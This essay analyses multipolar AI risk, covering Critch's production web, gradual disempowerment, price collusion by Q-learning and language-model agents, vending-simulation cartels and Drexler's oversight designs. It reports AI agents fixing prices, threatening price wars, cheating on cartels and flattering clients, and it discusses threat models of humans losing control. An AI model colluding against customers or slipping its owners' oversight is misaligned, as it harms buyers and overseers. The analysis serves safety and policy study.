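*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes what could happen if all of these obstacles failed. In the main story, technology companies sell software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can direct their staff without them. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The mostly automated ones trade with each other faster than people can follow, and within a few years this "production web" no longer needs any outside company. People receive plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can show a court or a regulator that the companies are doing harm. The boards can't tell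 whether the companies still serve people or only keep them content. Eventually, the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people die out.

Critch retells the story with different details to show that the ending stays the same. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves instead of being left behind, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose business to countries with lax ones. Critch calls this kind of process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it continues no matter who fills each role. His example is a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if the person in front changes or if someone stops to look in a shop window and then catches up.

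This is close to Flint's test, applied to a whole economy instead of a single firm. It implies that fixing or shutting down one company's AI wouldn't change the outcome, because another company would take its place. Critch thinks people should still make each AI system safe, but also reduce the competitive pressure.

The argument's weak point is explaining why companies owned by shareholders would keep maximizing production after it stopped benefiting the shareholders. When challenged on this, Critch described a board that meets regularly with its AI chief executive to keep it on course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act with less and less consultation, while wishing other boards would stop doing the same. The AI obeys the board throughout, but the company still drifts away from what the directors want.

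That part of the story is believable, because programmers already make the same trade when they approve changes without reading them. The ending requires much more, because an AI system that still obeyed its board could report that the farmland was running out, and the directors would want to fix this since they need food too. Either the AI would have to hide the problem, or the boards would have to know about it and still fail to agree on a remedy they all wanted.

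### Gradual disempowerment

In a 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit and colleagues called a broader version of this worry "gradual disempowerment." In their account, people lose influence bit by bit because institutions come to need them less, without any AI system seizing power. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarizes the argument in three domains. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then takes over economic decisions. In culture, AI produces most of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, officials come to rely on AI to run a state that works efficiently but leaves citizens no real part in governing it.

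Jedlička mainly objects that the feedback in this account only ever makes things worse. He expects people to notice what is happening and fight over it, and countries to adopt AI at different speeds. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. He also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before such AI exists.

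Uber's drivers and Amazon's warehouse managers have already resisted in this way, with some success. But they could resist only because they were still doing the work, so if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people's work will stop mattering, such resistance should weaken as the process goes on. Jedlička makes a good case that people would oppose the change, but a much weaker case that they would succeed.

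*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its author calls "very rough", disputes the economic argument. It argues that even if nobody earns wages any more, people will still own the companies, so the income will go to them. Competition doesn't push owners to give up that income, because an owner can let her AI systems make as much money as possible, with no oversight, and still collect the profits. If AI systems did earn income of their own, governments could tax it.

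The same notes list reasons to expect that people could stop the process if it began to hurt them. There are few leading AI companies and few leading states, governments can regulate, and honest AI advisers could warn everyone early. On this view, a small group of people ending up owning nearly everything is the more likely danger. The author guesses that everybody losing power to AI that does what its developers want is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what its developers want. That is one person's estimate after a couple of days' work, but the question about ownership is the right one to ask.

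### Losing as owners and customers

Competition can remove people from a company's work without removing them from the economy. The ending Critch describes and full gradual disempowerment both require people to lose their place as owners and customers too.

Suppose two automated companies each earn 20% a year on their capital. One reinvests everything, while the other pays its owners 2% of its capital each year and so grows at 18%. If they start out the same size, the first will be ten times as large as the second after about 137 years. The second company's payouts double roughly every four years, so its owners' income keeps growing while their share of the economy shrinks very slowly.

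A shrinking share would hurt them if larger companies could outbid them for things in fixed supply, such as land and fresh water. Critch's story ends roughly this way. But the larger companies also have owners, who need food and water themselves. The danger is greatest if the owners of the largest companies have stopped checking what the companies do or can no longer change it.

Competition can remove workers more easily than customers. Companies in a production web may sell mostly to each other, as steelmakers and machine builders do now, but this trade is profitable only if somebody eventually buys something for its own sake. If the final buyers are people, a company that makes things nobody wants will lose money. People would drop out as customers only if AI systems controlled large sums and spent them on purposes of their own. The notes on gradual disempowerment describe one way this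 could happen, in which people come to accept AI systems using some of the economy as they please, and the careful owners who object become a shrinking minority. Competition contributes to this if the more permissive owners grow faster, but people's beliefs must also change.

The answer is different for people who own very little. A family that lives on wages loses its income when it loses its jobs. Unless taxes or gifts replace the wages, the family can buy much less, so companies have less reason to make anything for it, even while the economy as a whole still serves the people who own companies. For most people this is a more immediate danger than Critch's ending, and it doesn't require AI systems to disobey anyone.

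Human checkpoints could therefore disappear long before human ownership does. People might own an economy of companies that no person supervises and earn a good income from it. They would keep the formal right to change a company's purpose, but they would lose business by using it whenever their competitors didn't follow. That would make the right most useful to owners who could act together or whose companies faced little competition.

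## Joint results that no single bounded agent was asked for

Market selection acts on whole companies, but even if no company fails, agents could also drift towards an aim that nobody gave them. Pricing is the best-studied case, because researchers can calculate what competing sellers should charge and compare it with what agents do charge.

Quite different kinds of behavior can look like teamwork. Suppose two supermarkets in a town each use an agent to price strawberries, and both charge $3 a punnet when competition should have brought the price down to $2.50.

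| What is going on | Why both charge $3 | What happens if one shop drops to $2.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | Neither agent has tried a lower price | The shop wins customers and keeps the lower price |
| Stable joint pattern | Each agent answers the other's price cuts with its own | The other shop cuts too, the gain disappears, and both drift back to $3 |
| Joint goal | Both agents are trying to keep strawberries expensive | The agents look for another way to keep them expensive |

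A stable joint pattern passes the optimizer test from the previous section because the price recovers after a disturbance, but neither agent needs to have a goal for the town's strawberry price. Agents with a joint goal would look for new means when the old ones failed, and would accept a worse result for themselves to reach that goal.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues published the standard demonstration, using programs that set prices by Q-learning. This is an older machine-learning method in which a program keeps a score for every price it could charge in every situation. Here the situation is what the sellers charged last time. After each period the program updates the score of the price it chose:

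new score = (1 − a) × (old score) + a × (profit now + d × best score in the next situation).

The number a sets how fast the program learns, and d sets how much weight it gives future profit. Because of the last term, a price cut that pays well today gets a poor score if it leads the competitor to charge less too.

In the simplest version of their market, two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make. The demand formula gives these profits per period:

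| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47, the competitive price | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge $1.92, as a monopolist would | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| The first cuts to $1.66, the second stays at $1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

A seller who cared only about today would cut her price and gain about 7. If she and her competitor then both charged $1.47 for a single period, she would lose 11.5, more than she gained from the cut. With d at 0.95, charging $1.92 forever is worth about 675 in total, while cutting once and then facing the competitive price forever is worth about 465. Keeping the high price is better whenever d is above about 0.39.

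Calvano and colleagues found that their programs, given enough time to learn, settled into a stable joint pattern that kept prices above the competitive level. Roughly, a price cut brought a punishment that faded over several periods. Nobody had programmed the punishment, and the programs could communicate only through their prices.

Some economists doubt that punishment always explains the high prices. Hadfield and Koh cite work suggesting that learning programs may stop trying some prices too early to discover that undercutting would be profitable. High prices would then be a side effect of poor learning, and a program that explored more would compete them away. Q-learning also takes a long time to train and is easy for competitors to exploit, so for some years it was unclear whether these results mattered outside a laboratory.

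The main evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues reported in 2024 that profit margins rose after stations adopted it, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations shared a local market, margins rose only if both had adopted. Better demand prediction should have helped stations without competitors too, so the software more likely weakened competition. But the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in their pricing, and they couldn't see how it worked. The result is consistent with a stable joint pattern but doesn't establish one, because a person could have written a rule telling the software to match the station across the road.

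### Language models given the same market

Language models don't need the long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents based on GPT-4 in Calvano's market for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions told it to maximize the user's long-run profit, and didn't suggest cooperating with the competitor or mention that the competitor might be a program.

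The researchers tried two wordings. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both produced prices above $1.47. Agents reminded about sales charged $1.69 on average, and those reminded about profit charged considerably more, sometimes more than a monopolist would. In a separate auction experiment, bidders reminded that low bids are more profitable earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for bidders reminded that high bids win.

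To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and found that the agent charged about 4 cents more. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. So planning to avoid price wars raised the agents' prices, although it may explain only part of why prices stayed high.

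The agents' punishments were mild. With the profit wording, a 10-cent cut by the competitor was followed by a cut of about 1 cent in the next period. Because the agents' prices also tended to persist, a permanent 10-cent cut would eventually lower the other price by about 2 cents. At that rate, a seller who dropped from $1.92 to $1.66 for good would face a competitor at about $1.87 and earn 39 per period, more than the 33.8 she gave up. These are averages over ordinary price movements, and the agents might have reacted more strongly to a large cut. But when Fish and colleagues matched an agent with the profit wording against one with the sales wording, the second charged less and earned more. An agent willing to undercut could exploit the joint pattern the agents had found, and market selection should favour that agent.

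The result has held with a newer model, at least in this market. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit wording. The average price was $1.79 and the median $1.72, so the typical run ended a little over halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

A shopkeeper could take part in this without knowing it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said no. Competition law was mostly written for people who agree to fix prices, and these sellers have made no agreement. But ignorance may not protect the company. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

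### Where high prices break down

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested how much the pattern depends on the sellers being alike. Three language-model agents that valued future profit charged 36% above the competitive level, but four charged only 11% above it and five only 3%. Each seller has more to gain from undercutting when there are more sellers. If all customers buy from the cheapest seller, undercutting can double a seller's sales in a market of two and multiply them by five in a market of five.

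Mixing types of agent also weakened the pattern. A patient agent facing one that cared mostly about immediate profit raised prices by only 10%. Language models facing Q-learning programs never settled on high prices within 1,000 periods, apparently because the Q-learning programs didn't respond to the signals in the other agents' prices.

The two papers report different results on patience. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, agents that put less weight on the future charged less, as theory predicts. Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit was better than later profit, and the average price fell only from $1.689 to $1.685. The agents even wrote about price wars more often. A vague preference for early profit may be a weaker instruction than a stated discount rate. Fish and colleagues' result also suggests that a company can't rely on a sensible-sounding instruction to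 make its pricing agent compete.

Agents can also avoid competing without jointly raising the price of any one product. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell and divided the products between them, as two grocers would if one stopped selling strawberries and the other stopped selling raspberries.

The number and variety of sellers may matter less if they all buy their agents from one supplier. Hadfield and Koh point out that a supplier could offer agents that are good at keeping prices high together, and sellers would have a reason to buy them. The supplier would then have chosen high prices as an aim, even though none of the sellers using the agents had.

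### Agreements between vending machines

The agents in those pricing studies couldn't talk to each other. In *Vending-Bench Arena*, the competitive version of Andon Labs' simulation, agents run rival machines at the same location and can email each other. Several have used email to fix prices.

Futurism reported early in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel. In May, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted an agreement, raised its main drink prices by about 34%, and threatened a price war against a machine that broke it. In June, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five games. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished last of the three.

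Andon Labs found a wider gap in its other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal in one of the games and later pursued it anyway.

A round in July suggests that these agreements are not joint goals, although they are explicit plans and so look more like joint goals than anything in the pricing studies. According to the Russian business site Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its two competitors to sell drinks for no less than $2.15 a bottle, when each bottle cost $1.50, and then charged $2.14 itself. Claude Opus 5 sold no water overnight and dropped its price to $2.14 the next day, and Sol complained to the simulated management about Opus 5's price.

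The agreement didn't last because matching a price cut is far too weak a punishment. Suppose customers buy 60 bottles a day and nearly always choose the cheapest. Three machines at $2.15 sell 20 bottles and earn $13 each. A machine that cuts its price to $2.14 sells all 60 and earns $38.40. If the others match it the next day, each earns $12.80 a day after that. The first machine to cut its price therefore gains about $25 on the first day and loses 20 cents on every later day.

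Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games of that round and broke 11 agreements. GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. An agent that plans to cheat on a cartel while negotiating it is using the cartel to increase its own balance. If a joint goal requires agents to be willing to give up something for the common result, these agents had a joint plan but no joint goal, and often their cooperation did not even last.

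In the newest round, run in September, Andon Labs found no collusion among Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 in four games. That is too few games to conclude that newer models have stopped colluding. A refusal may also come from caution about the simulation's rules, since Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because it was "probably against the rules."

In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post about simulated eight-round auctions, agents with an optional message channel negotiated and enforced price limits among themselves without being told to. As in the vending games, the agents formed an explicit joint plan, but here enforcing it also kept it stable for as long as an auction lasted.

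### How far the evidence reaches

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents, each with its own evaluation job, acted together against the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. This is the closest thing to an unassigned joint goal outside a simulation.

The pricing agents were not fully bounded. Like the software that bids for adverts, each had a small job but no finishing condition. Researchers would have to repeat the experiments with real limits to find out whether bounded tasks prevent the pattern, and the answer would probably depend on the limit. In the market above, each seller sells about 47 units when both charge $1.47 and about 37 when both charge $1.92. If each agent had to sell 45 units a period and could then stop, the two could not both charge $1.92. If each agent instead had to earn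 a profit of $30, both could do so only by charging about $1.69 or more, well above the competitive price. That target would be modest, but an owner might not know that reaching it depended on the other shop keeping its prices up.

All of these studies also put a few agents in a narrow setting where they are judged by the same kind of measure, such as profit on one product or the balance in one account. No experiment has found agents across a whole economy pursuing a common objective, and there is reason to doubt that the pricing results would add up to one, because joint patterns in different markets would often work against each other. For example, if petrol stations keep their margins high, supermarkets pay more for deliveries, so a supermarket's purchasing agent has reason to look for cheaper fuel.

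Customers pay too much, though, whether the agents share a goal or only tend to respond to price cuts. As in Critch's production web, replacing one agent probably wouldn't help. Someone would have to change the instructions, the number of sellers or how much the agents can see of each other's prices, and a shop owner who checked only her own agent would have no reason to make any of these changes.

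## Designs meant to keep the goal with people, and their costs

Checking one agent at a time can't fix problems that arise between agents, so some researchers have tried to design the whole arrangement. Drexler's 2019 report describes the most developed design, "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of AI systems that each provide a service, such as translation or engineering design. Together they could eventually do any task that people want done, including developing new services, and none would need a goal beyond its current job.

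He expected competition to help keep them that way. A system that does anything outside its job wastes computing power, so developers would tend to choose one that doesn't. But competition only discourages waste that the developer or customer pays for. The delivery platform had no reason to limit waiting time, because the couriers bore the cost.

### Choosing from a menu

Drexler disputed the idea that competition forces people to hand over the big decisions. He accepted that AI would control fast, tactical decisions, such as launching defensive missiles or trading shares. But he argued that strategy is slower, and that an AI system able to make an excellent strategic decision could also suggest several excellent options. A leader in a hurry could pick one by instinct. A leader could also approve a strategy that includes fast responses, as American nuclear strategy does.

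Suppose the grocery chain's AI proposes three strategies that it expects to earn $12.6 million, $12.4 million and $12.1 million. Letting the directors choose costs the chain at most $0.5 million in expected profit. But because their choice hardly affects profit, it gives them real influence only if the plans differ in some other way that they care about, for example if one closes two village shops. For this reason, Drexler wanted advisers to offer options with different mixes of cost, benefit and risk.

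An adviser might still push its client towards one option. Suppose an honest description of a plan worth $100,000 has a 50% chance of persuading the directors, and a flattering description of a plan worth $80,000 has a 90% chance. If developers score the adviser on average results, the flattering description scores $72,000 and the honest one $50,000. Drexler proposed scoring advice on what it would achieve if the client accepted it. The first plan then scores $100,000 and the second $80,000, and the adviser can't raise its score by making a plan sound better than it is. But he warned that clients may buy whichever advice appeals to them most, and companies would then sell them flattering advisers anyway.

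### One general model in every role

AI development since 2019 has made separate specialized systems look wasteful. Companies now train one general model, called a foundation model, and adapt it to many jobs. If a specialist system for each job cost $50 million to train, and a general model cost $5 billion plus $1 million for each job it learned, the general model would be cheaper for more than 102 jobs.

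In 2023 Drexler proposed the "open agency" model, which divides work into separate roles. A highly capable general model could fill any of them, so the design doesn't depend on specialized systems. Several models propose plans, others criticize them, and people choose with the critics' help. Agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps with schedules and budgets, while separate monitors report problems so that people can revise the plan. He thought a single agent was fine for driving a car, but not for building a factory or developing a drug.

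If every role uses the same model, the critics are much less useful. Suppose each critic misses 20% of serious flaws. If three critics make independent mistakes, all three will miss only 0.8% of those flaws. If they are copies of one model, and half of each critic's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three will miss about 10%. Anthropic's office shop had this problem when its AI chief executive ran on the same model as its shopkeeper.

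In his later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that diverse competitors, critics and monitors would disrupt collusion, so a system could be trustworthy even if none of its parts was. The agents that broke their own cartels in Andon Labs' vending simulation give this argument some support. But a firm would have to pay for models that really differ, and only a few companies make the best ones.

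In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo described a more basic dilemma. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He worried most about the system that combines them, which would need to understand the world broadly and follow plans over long periods. If it had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue it. Today's orchestrators partly fit this description, though they usually work on one job for hours or days. Drexler's answer is to divide up the orchestrator's work too and let people choose the plan, which takes more time.

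### Why agents beat tools

Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that arrangements like this are unstable. Gwern was criticizing a simpler proposal, in which AI would only answer questions and people would carry out every action. Holden Karnofsky had compared such a "tool AI" to Google Maps, which shows a route but doesn't drive the car.

Gwern argues on economic grounds that a person who approves each step eventually becomes the slowest and least accurate part of the process. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, the human partners at first chose most of the moves and later picked among the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, human errors, sometimes a misplaced click, decided more and more games. People mostly kept the job of preparing openings.

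The other argument is that agents also think better. A system that can choose which data to study, when to run a search and how long to work on a problem will learn more than one that can't. Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act and just report, so it can do at least as well as any tool. An agent could do that, but people choose tools because they aren't sure that an agent will hold back when it should.

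This criticism is weaker against Drexler's design than against tool AI, because his agents do act and people choose only the plans. How much weaker depends on what the owners want. In chess everyone agrees on what counts as winning, so the better player should choose the moves. Owners who want only profit are in nearly the same position, and once AI picks more profitable plans than they do, choosing for themselves costs them money. Owners who also care about the village shops still have to decide how to weigh the shops against profit.

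*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organization RAND, tries to estimate the cost of limiting AI to assisting people. It compares a simulated economy with that limit to one where AI agents can replace workers and researchers. The economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average and was about 3.6 times as large by 2045. The median gap was 2.6 points, which would make it only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years, so a minority of runs with explosive growth probably account for much of the difference.

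The model assumes that the safety problems are solved and that the transition costs little. It also assumes that human population growth limits the assistive economy, so that economy's slower growth is almost automatic. An open agency would fall somewhere between the two, because agents would do the work while people chose the plans. Still, the result suggests why governments might hesitate to restrict agents.

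### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that a growing share of people's jobs will consist of controlling AI. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan expected most future tasks to involve control or specification, which means stating what the AI should do.

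They base this on how slowly economies have absorbed earlier inventions. In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) uses the example of electricity. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. The large gains came only after about 40 years, when firms had reorganized their factories around the assembly line. He thinks AI is at the start of a similar process.

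He divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering software the firm can vouch for. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the work, so by Amdahl's formula even writing it instantly would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. Evidence from 2026 partly supports him. Programmers wrote far more code but released only somewhat more software, and people still made most of the planning decisions in Claude Code.

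The evidence also shows firms cutting the control work he expects to grow. The software company that tried to double its engineers' output now has people review a smaller share of changes, and automated monitors do most of the checking on Anthropic's agents. Checking may therefore become a larger share of all work without becoming a larger share of people's work.

Narayanan gives a better reason to expect slow change, which is that AI agents are much less reliable than their test scores suggest. His team found that over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points. If an agent always gets the same 70% of invoices right, it can take over those invoices, but if it fails on an unpredictable 30%, somebody has to check every invoice. He concludes that for now an agent can be general-purpose, automated, or used for high-stakes work,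 but only two of the three at once.

This describes what works well, but companies don't always wait until a design works well before using it. Anthropic has made automated approval the default for a general-purpose agent that some people use on important systems. Andon Labs let agents hire people. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will follow the same path as earlier technologies. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads has risen faster than one would expect from a process lasting decades, even if the company measured that share generously.

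Narayanan considers a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", even if the AI does what its developers want. He says that preventing it will take policy and politics.

### Five devices and their price

A firm can try to keep its goal with people in several ways. The table gives rough yearly costs for the grocery chain. These are based on invented figures, so their relative sizes matter more than the exact amounts.

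| Device | Pressure it answers | What the chain gives up | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | An open-ended goal always has a use for more money | Some profitable orders in busy weeks | $50,000 |
| Mandate that expires unless renewed | Agents continue after the reason for a job has gone | Staff time, and losses between renewals | $50,000 |
| Approval only for large or irreversible steps | One person can't review everything | Time, while deals wait | $300,000 |
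| Random audit | Reviewers stop looking closely, and agents learn what they let through | Auditors' time | $60,000 |
| Human owner for each profit measure | Nobody answers for what a number leaves out | Managers' time | $125,000 |

A spending cap costs nothing in an ordinary week. The chain buys about $7.5 million of goods a week, so suppose it caps the purchasing agent at $8.25 million. If the cap blocks $500,000 of orders twice a year, and those orders would have earned 5%, the chain loses $50,000 a year. As with the advertising budget, the weak point is the person who can raise the cap, so that should be someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the agent's results.

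When a mandate has an expiry date, work under it stops unless someone renews it, much as OpenAI's shutdown timers make stopping the default for single jobs. Suppose the chain has 200 mandates and each renewal takes $30 of staff time. A fifth of the mandates become outdated each year, and an outdated one loses $100 a week until its next renewal. Renewing yearly would cost $6,000 in staff time, but outdated mandates would lose about $104,000. Renewing weekly would cost $312,000 in staff time. The total is lowest with renewals about every 12 weeks, which would cost about $25,000 in staff time and lose about $25,000 to outdated mandates.

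People can also approve renewals without reading them, so the person renewing needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. When a mandate lapses, the agent should also stop safely. The strawberry agent should complete the orders it has placed and place no new ones, because stopping halfway would leave growers with unsold fruit and shops with none.

Approval for selected steps is the most expensive of the five designs because work has to wait for it. Suppose 24 of the 1,500 weekly proposals are large or hard to reverse, and the purchasing manager spends an hour on each. These reviews fill 80% of her 30 hours a week, and by the queueing model each proposal takes about 0.8 of a working day to get through review. If each day of delay costs $200 per proposal, the chain loses about $208,000 a year, and her time costs another $94,000. At 30 proposals a week the queue would keep growing, so the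 chain can send her at most about one proposal in 60.

The chain can shorten that list by making more steps reversible. If a supply contract lets the chain cancel within 14 days, the agent can sign it immediately and the manager can review it later. The grower may charge for that right, but waiting could cost more.

Random audits look at finished work, so they delay nothing. Suppose an auditor spends an hour on each of 20 jobs a week, out of the agent's 1,500. If she finds no serious faults in a quarter, after checking 260 jobs, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.2% of all jobs are faulty. There could still be more than 200 faulty jobs in the quarter. Audits are therefore good at finding common faults but can easily miss rare disasters, which the approvals have to catch. Drexler argues against having one opaque process do, report and audit the work. By the same reasoning, the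 auditor shouldn't report to the manager whose agent she checks.

The last design gives each measure that an agent tries to improve one named owner, who can change the measure or stop the agent and who answers for what the measure leaves out. The owner of the strawberry profit figure would have to know that it excludes customers who leave when the shelf is empty. With ten such measures and four hours a week for each, the cost is about $125,000. The design also slows the work somewhat, because an orchestrator can't set subagents to work on a measure it has invented until somebody agrees to own it. An owner whose bonus depends only on the number will defend it when she should question it.

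Approvals account for about half of the total. A firm under pressure will probably cut them first, as software companies have done, but it could keep the other four devices, which barely slow the work.

### Costs that one firm can't carry alone

Together the devices would cost the grocery chain just under $600,000 a year, or about 5% of its target profit. That is 11 cents on every $100 of sales, which a chain with loyal customers could afford. But in a business where a day's delay costs ten times as much, the approvals alone would cost more than $2 million a year. A competitor without them could spend that money on lower prices or better products, and its advantage would depend on how much faster it grew as a result.

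Much of the benefit also goes to other people. Suppose the owner of the strawberry price measure finds that her agent and the competitor's are both keeping the price above the competitive level. If she tells her agent to compete properly, shoppers gain and the chain loses. The goal stays with a person, but it is still the chain's profit.

A rule that applied to every chain would remove the competitive disadvantage, and the chains could all pass the small extra cost on in their prices. Such a rule works best for safeguards that leave records. An inspector can check a spending cap, an expiry date or a list of audited jobs in a few hours, but it is much harder to check whether a manager thought before approving something. Existing legal duties cover only some of these decisions, and they mostly require human oversight, which is the hardest to inspect.

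Liability lets each firm choose its own devices, but a firm with few assets can ignore damages it could never pay. Compulsory insurance would fix much of this. In the earlier case, where one decision in 10,000 does $200,000 of harm and a $10 review catches 80% of such errors, an insurer would have to charge at least $20 per decision without reviews and $4 with them. Even a firm with almost no assets would then save $6 per decision by reviewing, after paying for the review. The insurer would need to know that the reviews work, so it would have a reason to demand audits. Liability doesn't help much when nobody can trace the harm to one firm, as when prices stay high because of how several agents respond to each other.

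Rules also need enough countries to adopt them. Ngo thought people shouldn't rely on global coordination to prevent open-ended AI, because such coordination is hard and humans are generally bad at it. Drexler admitted that his own approach might need coordination that is hard to achieve.

He later answers, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, that AI could make everyone so much richer that fighting over shares becomes less worthwhile. He assumes that the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so each doubling adds the same amount. If a country has half of today's resources and the total grows a thousandfold, keeping its half adds 6.9 units of value, while raising its share to 90% adds only 0.6 more. On this assumption, it shouldn't try for 90% if the attempt carries more than about an 8% chance of losing the whole expansion.

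That is a reasonable argument for cooperation between countries that believe in the expansion and understand the risk, although many gambles have less than an 8% chance of failure. The argument doesn't apply well to companies. Shareholders can spread their money over many firms, so they would want each one to take more risk than a country should. Companies may also be competing for a market that won't grow a thousandfold, such as the shoppers in a town with two grocery chains.
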